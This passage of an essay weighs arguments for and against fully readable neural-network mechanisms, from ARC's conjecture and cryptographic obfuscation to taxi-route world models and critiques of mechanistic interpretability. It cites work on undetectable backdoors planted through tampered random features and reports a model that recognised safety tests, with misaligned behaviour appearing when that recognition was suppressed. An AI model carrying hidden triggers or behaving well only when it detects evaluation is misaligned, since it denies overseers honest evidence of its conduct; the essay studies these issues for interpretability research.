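One objector in that discussion cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, since many facts about simple programs seem to have no explanation shorter than running the programs and looking. ARC replies that most such facts aren't surprising enough to need an explanation. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to expect among all the statements of that complexity, which narrows the claim without showing that it is true.

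The conjecture resembles the necessity claim in form, since it covers every circuit with the property. But it is much weaker than a claim that every such circuit has a readable mechanism. The advice may be longer than the circuit, although ARC suspects it could be nearly as short. Like ARC's estimates of accuracy, the advice also need not make sense to a person. When asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation of a network's low loss, a proponent replied that the explanation would have to include the regularities the network had learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

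The research programme also has few results on this point so far. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

### Short without being readable

Even if competence guaranteed a short explanation, people might not understand it. The cellular automaton Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells using a table with eight entries. The table is easy to apply, but the automaton can simulate any computer, so no general shortcut predicts what it will eventually do. Similarly, ARC could not fully explain the *AlgZoo* network with 432 weights, though those weights would fit on a page or two.

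This weakens every argument from simplicity or compression, and it bears on both the typicality claim and the necessity claim. It doesn't refute either claim, because a short description that looks opaque may have a readable equivalent.

### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptographers have studied how to make programs unreadable. Their most ambitious goal was an obfuscator that would rewrite any program so that it works the same but reveals nothing except its inputs and outputs. Barak and colleagues (2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for all programs.

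Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient procedure should be able to tell which one was obfuscated, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) shows how to achieve this if several well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The Alignment Research Center describes the guarantee as hiding everything about the algorithm beyond its input-output behaviour, but that is the stronger goal that Barak and colleagues ruled out in general.

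The weaker guarantee is already a problem for anyone who wants to read a mechanism from weights. Suppose one program checks strings of 40 brackets with a stack, another checks them by cancelling matching pairs, and someone pads both programs to the same size and obfuscates them. No efficient analysis could determine from the obfuscated code which method the original used. A large enough network can imitate any such program on inputs of a fixed length, so someone could build the obfuscated program into a network that classifies every string correctly.

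Whether this network refutes the necessity claim depends on what a description may include. The instruction "Take the stack program and obfuscate it with this method and this random seed" is short and determines every step of the computation, but nobody could efficiently find it by studying the network. Obfuscation refutes the separate claim that anyone with the weights of a successful network can always work out how it was made.

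A program that someone has deliberately hidden is weak evidence about typical networks. In the essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that a network's weights could in principle hide deception from any inspection, but argues that the algorithms networks learn are a special class and far from maximally cryptographic. He compares them with ordinary software, where no method can verify arbitrary programs but engineers do verify some important ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. There may also be no gradual path by which gradient descent could learn cryptography, since it improves a network in small steps and a slightly wrong piece of cryptography is usually useless. Neither argument proves that learned algorithms are readable.

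The assumption also fails if the person training the network is an adversary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed that for certain simple kinds of network, a trainer can plant a hidden trigger by tampering with the random starting features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can detect the trigger, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The Alignment Research Center hopes to get around obfuscation by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

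### A map with impossible streets

A model may also perform a task well through a patchwork of methods that doesn't match any single picture of the task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, and probes could usually recover the current intersection from their activations. Both results suggested that the models had learned the street map.

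The researchers then applied tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, allow the same continuations, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. A model trained on shortest routes passed this test in about a tenth of cases. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. Forcing the model off its chosen route at 1 per cent of the turns cut its success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

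This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes an agent that can handle every goal up to a certain length. The taxi model failed as soon as its situation became unusual. The training data also mattered. A model trained on random walks through the city instead of efficient routes passed the first test about half the time, and almost always distinguished routes that led to different places.

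The experiment shows that near-perfect next-token predictions don't imply one coherent world model, which counts against the typicality claim wherever the expected mechanism is such a model. It doesn't show what the network does instead. An incoherent map could come from a collection of partial rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, which were mostly readable one by one but not yet as a whole.

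### Complex systems and lost exceptions

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should expect this kind of failure. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the brain, where many weak interactions produce patterns that no single part contains. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no more reason for AI researchers to trace individual neurons.

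Their main argument is that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. The paragraph leaves out the many rare exceptions, where much of a model's ability lies and where dangerous failures tend to occur.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed in one study when researchers randomised layers of the network. A 2023 analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, took months, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into a few meaningful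 features, after disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify, strengthen or suppress.

For large language models, this argument counts even against the existence claim, since nobody has built a readable program that writes as they do. It is much weaker for brackets, where a paragraph can describe a complete solution and the hand-built networks can be very small, as their inference about size suggests. But the *AlgZoo* network shows that a system can be hard to explain without being terabytes in size. The point about exceptions applies better to brackets, since some of Li and colleagues' networks needed one description for familiar strings and another for unfamiliar ones.

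*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came out of interpretability, including a record-setting image classifier from 2013 and better language model designs after the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. These successes are weak evidence that whole mechanisms are readable, because a partial insight can lead to a better design.

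### Full explanation or useful understanding

Researchers who still want full explanations mostly answer that the difficulty is real but not known to be insurmountable. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares understanding a network to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program, because it exposes wrong assumptions that people didn't know they were making. Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, points out that circuits have become smaller. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, while his group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of explanation, and that full understanding might be impossible.

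Vaintrob, answering an earlier critic, disputes that a complex system must be opaque. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking its crystals, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If networks separate scales in this way, a person could understand a high-level behaviour without accounting for every neuron. He offers this as a plausible story to counter blanket pessimism, and doesn't put its probability above 50 per cent. On his account, as on Hendrycks and Hiscott's, a readable mechanism would describe large-scale parts, which brings their positions closer together.

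A commenter on Gao's post said humans can't fully understand an AI system because models absorb too much detail about the world, which is much the same reason Lillicrap and Kording give. The commenter added that explaining only what bears on one question doesn't help, since a perfect answer must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would overturn it. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own explanation while the whole has none. For brackets, this would mean that a network has a readable rule for each kind of string but no readable rule for choosing among them.

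Other researchers have stopped aiming for completeness. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its interpretability team turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where partial understanding has a measurable use. Its leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests but had become better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They did this without knowing the circuit that produces the recognition, so the example supports the top-down approach at least as well as the mechanistic one. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that reverse-engineering whole networks will succeed.

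*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, includes a dispute over how complete an explanation must be. One side wanted about 99 per cent of a large model's performance explained. The small model GPT-2 already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline, so an explanation that recovered 90 per cent of that improvement might cover only what weak models can also do. An extreme example comes from classifying bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced. The explanation "it rejects everything" matches a perfect classifier on 99.4 per cent of random strings of length 40 but leaves out everything about nesting.

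The other side doubted that such a high figure was necessary or attainable. On this view, models are largely stacks of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, and the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places that researchers can study directly. Someone with this view can reject the typicality claim for complete mechanisms and still expect to find readable parts in most networks.
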